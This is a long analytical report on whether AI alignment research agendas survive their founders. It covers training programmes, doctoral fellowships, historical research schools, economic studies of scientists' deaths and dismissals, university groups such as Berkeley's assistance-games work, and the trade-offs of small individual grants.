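| AI Safety Camp | 3 months, often part-time | None available when the 2026 call went out | 32 projects in 2025 | Teams look for their own funding |
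| Dovetail | 10 weeks, half-time to full-time | £36,000 a year, pro rata | About 4 to 6 | Some fellows stay for a year |
| Paid assistant | As long as the money lasts | $25 an hour in Altair's case | Usually one | No standard next step |

### Where the trainees went

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, the last of which ran in summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning in alignment or control, a category that generally includes safety teams at AI companies. Another 29%, or about 21 people, were doing independent alignment research. That is at least 13% of all alumni of the four programmes, even without counting any who didn't reply. MATS was therefore training people for the grant system as well as for employers. One respondent had tried working on short-term grants and found it too stressful.

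The scholars who took the spring 2024 extension had more trouble finding jobs. MATS heard from 18 of the 36 about five months later. Six were doing independent research, four were doing doctorates and three had no work. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone succeeding. Some of the six may have been independent mainly because they couldn't get the job they wanted.

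Later figures look better. MATS now reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI safety or security. It also received 123 replies to a survey in the third quarter of 2025, though it warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to answer. When these alumni explained how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A stronger CV and a good reference make it easier both to stay in the field and to leave the mentor's agenda.

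It is hard to know how many of these people would have done just as well without the training. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, examined 17 programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. She was struck that 30% of the alumni in MATS's 2024 survey would have taken part without a stipend, since people that keen might have found their own way into the field. MATS found that 24% of scholars in its winter 2023–24 cohort might otherwise have spent the time doing alignment research without a mentor. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to Thomas-Walters that the programme mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety faster, and that not every placement has to be one that wouldn't have happened otherwise.

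AI Safety Camp's organisers commissioned an outside assessment from Arb Research, whose directors, Gavin and Misha Yagudin, are both alumni of the camp. Sam Holton, who did the investigation, looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Apart from their camp projects, 21 had published on AI or AI safety since taking part but not before. Holton removed those who already had research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight who had plausibly changed career because of the camp. He estimated that between 5% and 10% of participants become safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. With about 100 participants a year, his middle estimates of the cost of each new researcher were

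$60,000 ÷ (5% × 100) = $12,000 and $300,000 ÷ (10% × 100) = $30,000.

This is cheap for the field but slow for a project lead looking for a successor. A team has about four people, so at Holton's rates a lead would have to run about three to five camps to bring in one new researcher, who might then work on something else. The estimate leaves out participants who were already on their way into alignment research, and some of the best candidates could be among them.

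Nobody has published a count of how many trainees stayed with their mentor's agenda. One MATS alumnus reported almost two years of continuous research discussions with their mentor, and another was trying to turn an idea from the programme into a doctoral project at Imperial College London. These cases may be typical or very unusual. MATS knows who mentored whom, and most jobs and publications are public, so it would not be difficult to count how many alumni were still publishing on the agenda after two or three years, and how many of them still had the mentor as a co-author. Alumni who published on the agenda without the mentor would be the strongest evidence that it could continue.

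Some alumni have started their own agendas. Jesse Hoogland told MATS that something like developmental interpretability would probably have emerged anyway, but that the programme had probably brought it forward by more than a year.

### The dispute over doctoral funding

Some funders pay for doctorates instead. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems can cooperate, received 240 applications for its latest fellowships and selected 14 people, according to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, has a doctoral fellowship named after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Applicants need a supervisor who will support research on preventing AI from causing human extinction, and they must submit a technical specification of their proposed research.

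One critic of the Buterin fellowship thinks that conditions like these steer students away from the most unusual alignment problems. The critic argues that academic approval can't show whether a student has made progress on the core problems, because no journal, conference or group of professors focuses on them, and that students can't write a technical specification for ideas nobody has had yet. The critic also suspects that professors exaggerate their interest to get money for students. Of about a dozen professors on the institute's list whom the critic knew something about, only one or two seemed likely to welcome a student doing truly exploratory work, though this was a guess and the critic asked for better data. The critic suggested that funders state explicitly that the money is not for impressing academics.

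But a student freed from academic standards still has to learn how to do research. One Manifund regrantor doubted it was wise to give talented young people one to three years' pay with no questions asked, because they might lack an adequate mentor, support and a good way to find out whether their ideas were working.

Marius Hobbhahn made a broader argument against relying on independent research soon after he founded Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for deception. He considered independent research a temporary solution for a small group of people. He thought hardly anyone with a family or an established career would take the risk, and in his experience women were less willing to take it than men, though he had not studied this in detail. He guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many suitable people as places for them. He wanted funders to support more organisations, starting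 with groups of up to five people at $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year. A full group would cost up to $1.5 million, about as much as 40 average grants from the Long-Term Future Fund.

Hobbhahn, who admitted he was biased because he had just started such an organisation, did not think a new group needed a great agenda of its own. He suggested that it could spend a year or so replicating other people's work or extending their agendas. This would help the founder of an agenda who has nobody to take it over. Hobbhahn also expected the group's members to develop their own ideas after a while, and then their own agendas. That would be good for them and probably for the field, but it might leave the original agenda's founder without a successor again.

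The critic of academic funding has a strong case on agendas like Kosoy's, because few professors could supervise them. But a successor doesn't have to learn the agenda during the doctorate. Harwood did his doctoral research on feedback loops in quantum mechanics, then learned agent foundations from someone outside the university system. For unusual theoretical agendas, a doctorate in a neighbouring subject followed by a year or two with the founder may be more realistic than either a doctorate on the agenda itself or a grant straight after a first degree. Harwood is only one case, though, and he hasn't had to run the agenda without Altair.

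### Many trainees and no successor

The field needs a steady supply of researchers who can go wherever they are useful, while an agenda needs one or two people who stay. A programme can do very well at the first task and contribute little to the second. Suppose a founder mentors ten people over several years. If a fifth of them stay with the agenda, a quarter of those who stay learn to choose its problems, and half of these have a paid post when the founder leaves, the expected number of successors is

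10 × 1/5 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.25.

The fractions are invented, but with similar numbers, the founder would probably still have no successor even after mentoring twice as many people. Keeping one promising person for five years might help more.

Founders also find it hard to identify a good successor. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers and later re-rated them. On average the ratings hardly changed, but individual ratings often moved by a point or more on a ten-point scale. Of the two who turned out strongest, one had at first seemed somewhat above average and the other below average. A founder who had to choose a successor after 12 weeks could easily pick the wrong person, which is one good reason to train several.

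To build a career, trainees need publications, references and then a job, and most jobs come with the employer's agenda. Those who want to lead their own work can often get more help with a new agenda than with an existing one. In August 2026, MATS opened applications for a Residency of 6 to 24 months for experienced researchers, with up to 30 places a year. Two years would be enough to learn much of someone else's agenda, but the Incubation track is for people founding new agendas or organisations and explicitly excludes those who want to join or extend an existing one. The Anchor track offers a two-year staff post to people who want to develop an independent agenda. A neuroscientist who hoped to take over from Steven Byrnes might fit the Bridge track, which helps experienced people from other fields move into AI safety, but MATS didn't design any of these three tracks for taking over another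 researcher's agenda.

More trainees will not automatically mean more people who can teach them. Weronika Żurek, whose review of the field's talent shortages Thomas-Walters also cites, estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research programmes in 2026, and thought the field was short of senior mentors, among others. A founder who takes on extra trainees has less time for each, including potential successors, who most need long conversations with the founder.

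Programmes can still bring an agenda's problems to people its founder has never supervised. Dovetail's suggested projects for 2025 included an open problem about natural latents that Wentworth and Lorell had posed, with a comment by Harwood as a possible starting point. One of that winter's fellows, Robert Adragna, worked on what the natural abstractions hypothesis assumes about the world and how researchers might test it. This gives Wentworth's agenda some continuity without requiring anything of him, even if no Dovetail fellow ever takes over from him.

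## Whether university research groups keep agendas going

A founder can train several people through short programmes and still have no successor. A professor seems more likely to have one, because doctoral students stay for years and the university usually has a post to fill when the professor leaves. The case against individual grants assumes that a university group would have kept the same agenda going after its leader lost interest, retired or died. Studies of such groups by historians and economists, mostly in chemistry, medicine and mathematics, support only part of this assumption.

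### Liebig's school and Thomson's

Historians of science use the term "research school" for a group of students and assistants who work under one director, usually in one laboratory, on a programme the director sets. *The Chemist Breeders* (Morrell, 1972) compares two of the earliest. Thomas Thomson opened his chemistry laboratory to students at Glasgow in 1818, and Justus Liebig opened his at Giessen, in Hesse, in 1824. By the 1840s Liebig probably ran the best research school in any science, while Thomson's had largely fallen apart.

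Morrell began with a model of what an ideal school needed at that time. The director needed a programme too big for one person and a reputation that kept pace with his ambitions. He needed a steady supply of motivated students and simple, fast and reliable techniques for them to use, preferably in a new field. The school had to be able to publish its results. The director also needed enough power in the university to protect the work, enough charisma that students wanted to be known as his pupils, and an institution willing to pay some of the costs.

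| Condition | Liebig at Giessen | Thomson at Glasgow |
|---|---|---|
| Programme | Organic chemistry, then a new field | Atomic weights, then minerals, with strong competitors |
| Reputation | Grew along with the school | Suffered badly after an attack by Berzelius in 1827 |
| Students | About 65 registered by 1843 | Four in the laboratory in 1839–40 |
| Techniques | Fast, reliable analysis of organic compounds | No reliable technique of his own |
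| Publication | His own journal, open to his students | Mostly books with Thomson as sole author |
| Power | Won most of his disputes | Lost much time to university politics |
| Charisma | Intensely loyal pupils | Pupils who respected him without much affection |
| Money | The state covered up to 15 students from 1839 | Thomson paid the running costs himself |

The techniques probably mattered most. To find out how much carbon a compound contained, Liebig burned it and passed the gas through five glass bulbs of potash solution, which absorbed the carbon dioxide. The gain in the bulbs' weight gave him the answer. Jöns Jacob Berzelius, the leading analyst of the day, used a method that took great manual skill. By Liebig's account, Berzelius had spent 18 months on about 21 analyses, while Liebig's laboratory had done 72 in three months. The ratio of the two rates is

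(72 ÷ 3) ÷ (21 ÷ 18) ≈ 21.

A student of ordinary ability could learn Liebig's method and publish competent work with it. In one year in the 1840s, fifteen students published 32 papers in Liebig's journal. Thomson's students had no such method, and he treated their findings as his own property. Several of the better ones went on to Liebig's laboratory in Giessen, some with Thomson's encouragement.

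In 1831 Glasgow gave Thomson a laboratory that cost about three times as much as the one Liebig got eight years later. But Thomson was already 58, and every extra student cost him money. His income fell from £587 in 1833–34 to about £200 six years later, and he could no longer afford an assistant.

These conditions explain why a school grows while its director is there, but not what happens after the director leaves. Thomson's case is discouraging on that point. From 1841 his nephew and former pupil, R. D. Thomson, ran the practical class and lectured on organic chemistry. In 1846 Thomson tried to resign in his nephew's favour, but the Lord Advocate, the Scottish law officer who dealt with the matter, refused. The post was salaried and the nephew was already doing part of the job, but the chair went next to Thomas Anderson, who had trained in Liebig's rival school.

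Liebig's influence spread much further. His former assistant August Wilhelm Hofmann ran the new College of Chemistry in London much as Liebig ran Giessen, and two other pupils published manuals of the laboratory's methods, which soon appeared in English. But only about a fifth of Liebig's students worked on organic chemistry problems that he suggested and directed. Many of the others went into industry or government. Liebig gave up laboratory teaching in 1852, and JCE Software's *Justus Liebig (1803-1873)* dates the decline of his influence from then.

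The Hessian government had also been funding Liebig himself more than organic chemistry. It raised his salary after he received offers from Antwerp, St Petersburg and Vienna, and by 1841 he was earning four times as much as in 1833. Those arrangements did not oblige anyone to continue his research if he accepted another offer.

Morrell acknowledged that his model tends to turn Liebig's success into a set of rules, which makes Thomson look worse. Two schools are also too few to show which conditions are necessary. But the importance of techniques fits what has happened in alignment. Developmental interpretability gives newcomers something to measure early on, as Liebig's method did. Vanessa Kosoy's agenda does not, and moving her to a university would not change that.

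### What happens after a leading scientist dies

Voluntary departures are weak evidence of how much a subject depends on one professor, because a professor may leave a subject that has run out of good problems and would have declined anyway. Economists have therefore studied professors' deaths, which usually have nothing to do with the state of the research.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, identified 112 eminent life scientists in the United States who died suddenly while still active in research. On average, they died at 57 and had published about 139 papers. The economists then followed 5,267 of the scientists' co-authors, all of them at American medical schools. They matched 96% of these co-authors, on traits such as career age and past output, with a researcher whose own eminent co-author had not died.

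After the death, the co-authors' output fell by 5% to 8% relative to the comparison group, with papers in widely cited journals counted more heavily. The fall became statistically significant after three or four years, and output showed no sign of recovering. Output without the dead scientist fell too, so the loss of joint papers explains only part of the decline. Most of the co-authors weren't working with the scientist at the time, and on average they had last published together nine years earlier.

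The fall was steeper among co-authors who worked on similar topics. Those whose collaborator had influence over research funding did not clearly lose more than the others. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the co-authors had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas. More than half of the co-authors had led a major grant of their own, so even well-funded researchers with secure careers could not fully make up for the loss.

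But a co-author's output doesn't show whether the agenda survived. A co-author might publish 8% less but work only on the dead scientist's problems, or publish as much as before on something else. The study also covers few potential successors. Only about 8% of the co-authors had trained with the scientist, and trainees who never got a post at a medical school are not included. The former trainees' output seems to have fallen less than other co-authors', but the difference could be due to chance.

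*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, a later study by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, comes closer to measuring what happens to an agenda because it counts papers by subject instead of by author. The economists started with 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, and took the papers each had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. For each paper, an algorithm used keywords, titles and abstracts to find others on closely related topics, and the economists treated each resulting set as a small subfield.

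One of the 452 was Ira Herskowitz, a biologist in San Francisco who died in 2003. His 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores was closely related to 72 other papers, some by his collaborators and some by people he may never have met. The full sample had 3,076 subfields in which a leading scientist had died, and 31,142 comparison subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

After a death, papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers. In a subfield with 100 papers a year, the change would therefore be roughly

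(11 × −0.207) + (89 × 0.086) ≈ −2.3 + 7.7 = +5.4 papers.

That is close to the 5.2% overall rise the economists estimated directly, though their estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change.

The newcomers mostly came from other fields. They had not been the dead scientist's rivals, and they worked on the subfield's main questions. But the growth came mainly from papers that did not cite the dead scientist. These papers drew on more recent work from elsewhere and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Work on the problems continued, but no one took over leadership of the dead scientist's agenda. The former collaborators, who were best placed to do so, were publishing less on those problems than before.

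Advance warning of a leader's death does not seem to have made much difference to the subfield afterward. About half of the 452 scientists died after a long illness, and Azoulay and colleagues considered whether some of them had used that time to choose the subfield's next leaders. The main results held for both expected and sudden deaths. This doesn't show that planning is useless, because nobody recorded which scientists tried it.

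Collaborators can also keep newcomers out. Fewer outsiders entered a subfield where the scientist's co-authors sat on funding panels, wrote journal editorials or held a large share of the subfield's grants. Not all of these differences were statistically significant. If the differences are real, a strong group can protect its approach for a while after the leader dies, but the field may get fewer new ideas as a result.

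The economists warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure. They expect insiders to take over more often in fields that need expensive shared equipment, and they think new people may take over more easily in fields where researchers work alone. Alignment has some work of each kind. It also has far fewer people who might step in. American medical schools and teaching hospitals had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015. If one in a thousand of them took up a subject, it would gain 200 researchers, while the same share of the roughly 700 people in technical AI safety would be less than one. Machine-learning researchers outside the field could make up some of the difference, but probably more for experimental work than for a theory of agency.

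### Doctoral students after the dismissals of 1933

In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most university professors. By the end of 1934, German universities had lost 41 of their 224 mathematicians. The mathematicians they lost were younger on average than those who remained, and their work was cited much more heavily. Göttingen lost 10 of 17, while Munich and several other departments lost nobody.

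Waldinger (2010), in *Quality matters*, used the dismissals to estimate how much a department's quality affects its doctoral students. He used records of 690 people who completed a doctorate in mathematics in Germany between 1923 and 1938 to compare students before and after the dismissals, in departments that lost professors and departments that did not. This comparison addresses the problem that good students tend to choose good departments. The table shows his estimates beside the figures for all 690 students. One standard deviation is a common measure of how much departments differ.

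| Outcome | All 690 students | Effect of a department one standard deviation better |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24.1% | +13 percentage points |
| Later became a full professor | 18.7% | +10 percentage points |
| Received at least one citation | 29.9% | +16 percentage points |
| Average lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects were large and lasted for whole careers. They are the best evidence here that a university department gives young researchers something they would find hard to get alone.

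However, Waldinger measured the average quality of a department, and a student's own supervisor is only one part of that. Suppose a department has three professors who score 1, 2 and 3 for citations, and so an average of 2. If the government dismisses the professor who scores 1, the average rises to 2.5, even though that professor's students have lost their supervisor. Aachen's average likewise rose after it lost three of its seven mathematicians. We therefore can't use the estimates to work out how losing a supervisor affects a student, and Waldinger did not track whether students kept working on their supervisors' problems. The records also leave out students who gave up before finishing.

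Established researchers seem to depend much less on their department. In *Peer Effects in Science*, a companion study of physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts, Waldinger (2009) found that losing good colleagues in their department did not reduce their output, but losing a co-author did, by about 13% in physics. He suggests that young researchers rely on the department because they don't yet have a professional network outside it. Professors in the same department may have little to do with each other's research, so a department of twenty can still contain an agenda that only one of them understands.

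### When a professor moves or retires

In the United States, federal agencies generally award a research grant to the university, with the professor named as the person responsible. If the professor moves, the university can ask the agency to approve a replacement, or give up the grant so that the professor's new university can take it over. Giving up the grant often makes more sense, because the agency chose the proposal partly for who would lead it. The money then follows the professor, much as an individual grant would. Private foundations can set their own rules.

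When a supervisor moves to another university, doctoral students who have nearly finished usually stay registered where they are and meet the supervisor online. First-year students may move too, if the new university will admit them and they are free to go. The others need a new supervisor, who will often want them to change topic. Postdocs usually depend on the professor's grant, so they have to follow it or find another job. The group can carry on quite well after the move, but in the new city and under the same leader.

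Retirement is a better test because the leader stops working. But it tends to come with years of warning, and a professor who expects to retire in three years will probably stop taking students who need five to finish. There may be no group left when the professor retires. Its best former members will have jobs elsewhere, and many will have started their own agendas.

Suppose a professor has five students at a time and each takes five years. One will finish every year, so 25 will finish over a 25-year career. If the department then advertises one post, at most one of them can have it. The other 24 may be excellent researchers who spread the group's methods widely, but they will not lead it. Many departments also prefer not to hire their own graduates, or at least want them to have worked somewhere else first.

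A department replacing a professor has courses to teach and wants the strongest candidate, so it may advertise for a computer scientist who works on machine learning rather than for someone on the same agenda. A professorship can be tied more closely to a subject. In 1930s Germany, Waldinger explains, each full professor held a chair for a particular subfield. But the next holder of such a chair could still choose different problems within the subfield.

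Filling a post can also take a long time. Most of the chairs left empty by the Nazi dismissals stayed empty for years, partly because appointments were slow and there were few suitable candidates. The states had also officially retired the dismissed professors and did not want to pay both a pension and a new salary. Those circumstances were extraordinary, but slow hiring is common, and a student who loses a supervisor in the second year cannot wait three years for a replacement.

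Unlike an individual grant, a university can keep paying students while they look for a new supervisor, and it will probably fund another researcher eventually. This support protects the people in the group and the teaching of the wider subject, but the department would have to decide separately to protect the agenda.

### Assistance games at Berkeley

Academic alignment groups are young, and few of their leaders have left. One of the best known is the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded in 2016. Its most distinctive agenda is assistance games, a way of designing machines to act under uncertainty about what people want.

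In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a goal, but only the person knows what it is. Both try to maximise

E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, hₜ, mₜ; θ) ],

where s is the state of the world, h and m are what the person and the machine do at time t, and γ gives later rewards less weight. R is the reward they share. It depends on θ, which stands for the person's preferences and is hidden from the machine. The machine has to work out θ from the person's behaviour, so it has a reason to watch, ask questions and accept correction.

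A simple example is a machine that must decide whether to act or let a person switch it off. Suppose it assigns a 60% chance to its plan being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance to it being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits, and the person allows only a good plan, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the machine does better by leaving the off switch to the person. This result weakens if the person makes mistakes or the machine becomes too confident in its estimate of what they want, and both possibilities have given students further problems to work on.

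Dylan Hadfield-Menell developed the first version as a doctoral student at Berkeley, with Russell and two other professors, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan. He is now a professor at MIT, where his group works on a much wider range of subjects, including how to test language models for harmful behaviour. Rohin Shah, who worked at the centre on how machines can learn people's preferences, went to Google DeepMind's safety team. Adam Gleave, the former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, did his doctorate with Russell and then founded FAR.AI, a nonprofit. Much of its work has been on how AI systems fail under attack.

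The agenda continued after these students left. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw, a later Berkeley student, published a method for solving much larger assistance games than before, and tested it on an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft. Russell and Dragan were again among the co-authors. Over about nine years, the centre had brought in new students who could do original work on the problem. Few independent researchers have managed to bring in new people this way.

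The Berkeley case is good evidence that a group can replace its junior members while its leaders stay. It does not yet show that others can take over from those leaders, since Russell was still involved. The careers of a few of the centre's most visible graduates are a poor sample, but they suggest that its students more often leave with an approach to alignment and a set of skills than make assistance games their life's work. If Russell stopped, Hadfield-Menell could certainly explain the agenda's next problems, but he has his own group and might not want to return to them.

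### David Krueger's move to Montreal

David Krueger's group is one whose leader did move. ARM Fund lists $200,000 in start-up computing for his Cambridge group, more than five times the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant. The money paid for equipment or computing time that several people could use, while the students' living costs and Krueger's salary presumably came from elsewhere. The fund's managers also recommended $12,321 for Alan Chan, of the Mila institute in Montreal, to spend four months working with academics in Cambridge.

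Krueger is now a professor at the University of Montreal, according to Transformer. Cambridge would normally keep any hardware it had bought, and any rented computing would have been used up, but neither would provide someone to supervise alignment research. The donors had helped to build a group at Cambridge, but its leader was as free to leave as an independent researcher, and his departure removed much of the reason to fund the group there.

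The grant was still useful, because students kept the research skills they had learned at Cambridge and some of the group's work had already spread. In 2022, Lauro Langosco, one of Krueger's students, published experiments with Krueger and others on goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Shah and his colleagues at Google DeepMind published further examples later that year. They could work on the problem without joining Krueger's group because the experiment was clear and easy to adapt.

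Finding out whether the move interrupted Krueger's agenda would require tracking, for a few years, who supervised the Cambridge students, what they wrote their theses on, and whether the university appointed anyone else in alignment. If Krueger resumed the work in Montreal with new students, the agenda would have continued through him and would depend on him as much as before.

Students also have reasons to leave that are unrelated to their supervisor. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to be in industry to work on the most advanced models. Thomson had the same trouble in Glasgow, where he complained in 1826 that his promising pupils usually disappeared "in the vortex of manufacture and business".

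### Trained people and continuing agendas

Waldinger's estimates are strong evidence that a good department produces better researchers, and that benefit does not depend on anyone staying with a supervisor's agenda. A university group also almost always includes people who could learn the work, and the usual individual grant does not pay for such people.

There is good historical evidence that groups spread methods, provided other people can use them. Universities may help by teaching students to write for readers they don't know. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that alignment researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual machine-learning venues, including that they didn't know how to write the papers and that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. An agenda whose author thinks this way will have trouble reaching the kind of outsiders who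 often took over a subject in the life sciences.

There is much less evidence that a university will continue the agenda itself. In the life sciences, after a leader died, their collaborators did less of the work and other people continued it in their own way. A department may want to keep a subject without caring about one professor's approach to it. Groups also change subject while their leaders are still there. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe have described how demand for supervisors and available funding drew some language researchers into mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how neural networks compute their answers. The same pressures could also lead a professor to leave a field.

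This weakens the fourth premise of the argument against individual grants, because a university does not have to appoint a successor either. But it makes a successor more likely to exist by giving perhaps twenty people several years each to learn the work. An independent researcher who could fund one long apprenticeship would have some of this advantage, but only one chance to find the right person.

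## The case for funding single researchers

Professors can train successors only for agendas they want to work on. Hobbhahn gave Wentworth's research as an example of work that was not a priority at any institution. For work like that, the realistic alternative to an individual grant was often to pursue it as an unpaid hobby. Defenders of the grants can therefore accept that the grants leave an agenda dependent on one person, and still argue that nobody would otherwise have worked on it full-time.

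### Agendas without an employer

Byrnes needed a grant because he did not want to move to another city, which ruled out a job at an alignment organisation. When he took up alignment in 2019, he hoped only to write helpful comments on other people's blog posts, and his first original ideas turned out to be bad. An employer seems very unlikely to have created a post in Boston for someone with that record, but a one-year grant committed his funders to very little.

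A funder can also support people it disagrees with more easily than an employer can. Wentworth and Evan Hubinger once discussed how they would each rank grant applications. They had very different views of what mattered most in alignment and expected their rankings to differ, but they thought they would mostly agree on which applications deserved any money. Each would fund a project that made sense under a view he thought was plausible but probably wrong. Alignment funders had plenty of money at the time, and it is harder to fund such projects when a fund has to turn down four applicants in five.

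Some evidence from outside alignment suggests that quick grants pay for work that would not otherwise happen. Tyler Cowen, Patrick Collison and Patrick Hsu ran Fast Grants, which funded research on COVID-19, and later surveyed the recipients. According to Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, while 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months. One recipient was the Yale team behind SalivaDirect, a successful spit test. The team could not get timely money from Yale's School of Public Health, although the university had an endowment of more than $30 billion.

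Recipients have a reason to speak well of a funder, and a survey of recipients cannot show what happened to similar projects that were not funded. Many of these scientists also had university posts and laboratories, so the survey is better evidence for funding people quickly than for funding people who work alone. In alignment, the claim that an agenda would not have existed without individual grants is most plausible for unusual theoretical agendas. Work on sparse autoencoders did not need such grants to exist, since Anthropic was doing it too.

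### The argument about ambitious research

In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, the interpretability researcher Dan Braun started an argument in 2026 about incentives in AI safety research. He wished the typical researcher would choose much more ambitious problems, and complained that both jobs and funding discouraged this. He wanted to thank people who had taken such risks without success so far, including those whose work had looked hopeless to others.

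Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research agreed about jobs, since many are at AI companies that push people towards whatever problems are currently important. He mostly disagreed about funding. He was glad that ARC had tried its approach, but could not think of any ambitious direction that he wanted the field to encourage more. He thought mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for AI safety because of what its researchers could have done instead. He also thought that interpretability research was worse because it had seemed ambitious.

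Braun replied that he had mixed up two kinds of praise. He thought few people would object to thanking researchers who give up money and outside recognition for work they believe in, and that the disagreement was over how much good it does to attack fundamental problems. His examples of worthwhile ambitious work included some mechanistic interpretability, deep learning theory, agent foundations and Byrnes's agenda. Someone pointed out in another comment that Byrnes does have funding. Braun accepted this, but guessed that Byrnes could earn at least ten times as much at an AI company. He did not blame grantmakers, because he thought it would be hard in any field to fund projects without short-term milestones.

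A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving then said that the foundation had granted around $40 million over the previous year to people who were trying to reduce the risk of misaligned AI, knew the LessWrong literature well, and were using mathematics to get stronger assurances of safety. The grantmaker did not think this settled the argument, and said the foundation wanted to spend more on such work.

The $40 million makes it hard to argue that funders ignore ambitious research, but little of it can have gone to people working alone. At the Long-Term Future Fund's rate of $100,000 per person-year, it would pay 400 people for a year, more than half the technical field. Most of it presumably went to organisations, so a theorist who doesn't belong to one could still be right to feel that the money was out of reach.

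A shortage of qualified evaluators may be a bigger obstacle than money. One commenter with long experience around grantmaking thought only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate the more ambitious proposals, and the evaluators they most wanted were largely the same 10 to 20 people they wished were doing all the research. If that is right, the people who understand an agenda well enough to judge it are also among the few who could continue it, so it can lack a funder and a successor for the same reason.

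Shlegeris's doubt about the value of the work is the more serious challenge to individual grants, because funding an agenda that would not otherwise have existed does no good if the agenda was not worth having. But the grants don't need a high success rate. Supporting 20 unusual agendas for two years each would cost about $4 million and occupy about 3% of the technical field, which would be worthwhile if even one of them mattered a great deal. Shlegeris could reply that the concern is the 20 researchers' time rather than the money. Whether the grants take up too much of that time depends on what the researchers would have done instead. Some would have worked on a company's safety team, while others would have left the field.

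### A small grant as a test

A few months' stipend is a cheap way to find out whether an idea is worth pursuing, and funders in other fields also use small grants this way. The US National Science Foundation lets its staff approve some small exploratory grants without the usual outside review. Lang (2024) wrote *Small, Fast Grants at the National Science Foundation* after three years and 250 grants at a private programme. When economists asked American research professors how they would use grants of different sizes, the professors tended to say they would start new projects with small grants and expand existing ones with large grants. A fund that wants new agendas therefore has some reason to keep its first grants small.

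Small grants look less cheap once the evaluator's time counts as a cost. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes staff time as the main limit on what the foundation can achieve, in a year when it expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety work. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post, one of the foundation's team leaders estimated that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Suppose such a person works 230 days a year and spends a day and a half on one small grant. The other grants this delays would be worth about

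$30,000,000 ÷ 230 × 1.5 ≈ $196,000,

or five times the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant.

This calculation is unfair to a fund whose managers evaluate grants in their spare time, because few of them would otherwise be granting tens of millions of dollars. It does explain why large funders avoid small grants even when they have plenty of money. The same team leader reported that Coefficient Giving had closed one of its open calls for proposals so that staff could focus on finding founders for new organisations. Open calls are one of the few ways a researcher unknown to grantmakers can get funding.

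Small grants are also no longer unusually fast. Twelve days after first talking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for him to set up an institute. The Long-Term Future Fund's usual wait in 2022 was more than twice as long. But Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, and most people with a strange idea about alignment could not expect such a quick decision.

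A funder may learn very little when a small grant fails. Scher, in *Aaron Scher's Shortform*, proposed a registry of AI safety projects, and warned that a failed attempt is almost no evidence against a technique unless someone competent made it. A little arithmetic shows why. Let *p* be the funder's initial estimate of the chance that an idea is good, and *s* the chance that this grantee would get a result if it were. If a bad idea never produces a result, then after a failure the chance that the idea is good is

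*p*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)].

If *p* starts at 20% and a skilled researcher with enough time has an *s* of 60%, a failure would lower *p* to 9%. A newcomer with six months might have an *s* of 10%, and a failure would lower *p* only to 18%, so the funder would have spent the money and learned almost nothing about the idea.

Someone also has to find out what came of each grant. The blogger Scott Alexander, who runs a small-grants programme, asked two cohorts of grantees for updates one to three years after their grants. Many had not answered by the time he published Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, and his request had apparently often gone to spam. Following up properly would take more of the evaluator's time, which was already the expensive part of making a grant.

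A small grant works better as a test of a researcher. After six months, a manager can see whether the grantee writes clearly, notices mistakes and has learned why the problem is hard, even if there are no results yet. This helps the manager decide whether to offer a longer grant, but it is of little use if the fund only offers another six months.

### Freedom to change direction

An independent researcher who loses faith in an agenda can drop it the same week, as Turner could when he moved from side effects to shard theory. A professor in the same position may have a student halfway through a thesis on the agenda and may have promised a funder results from it.

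Ordinary grants seem to hold scientists to plans they would rather change. In the Fast Grants survey, 78% of respondents said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding however they liked, and 57% spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications. But independent researchers on short stipends also have to apply for money, and they often have to reapply sooner.

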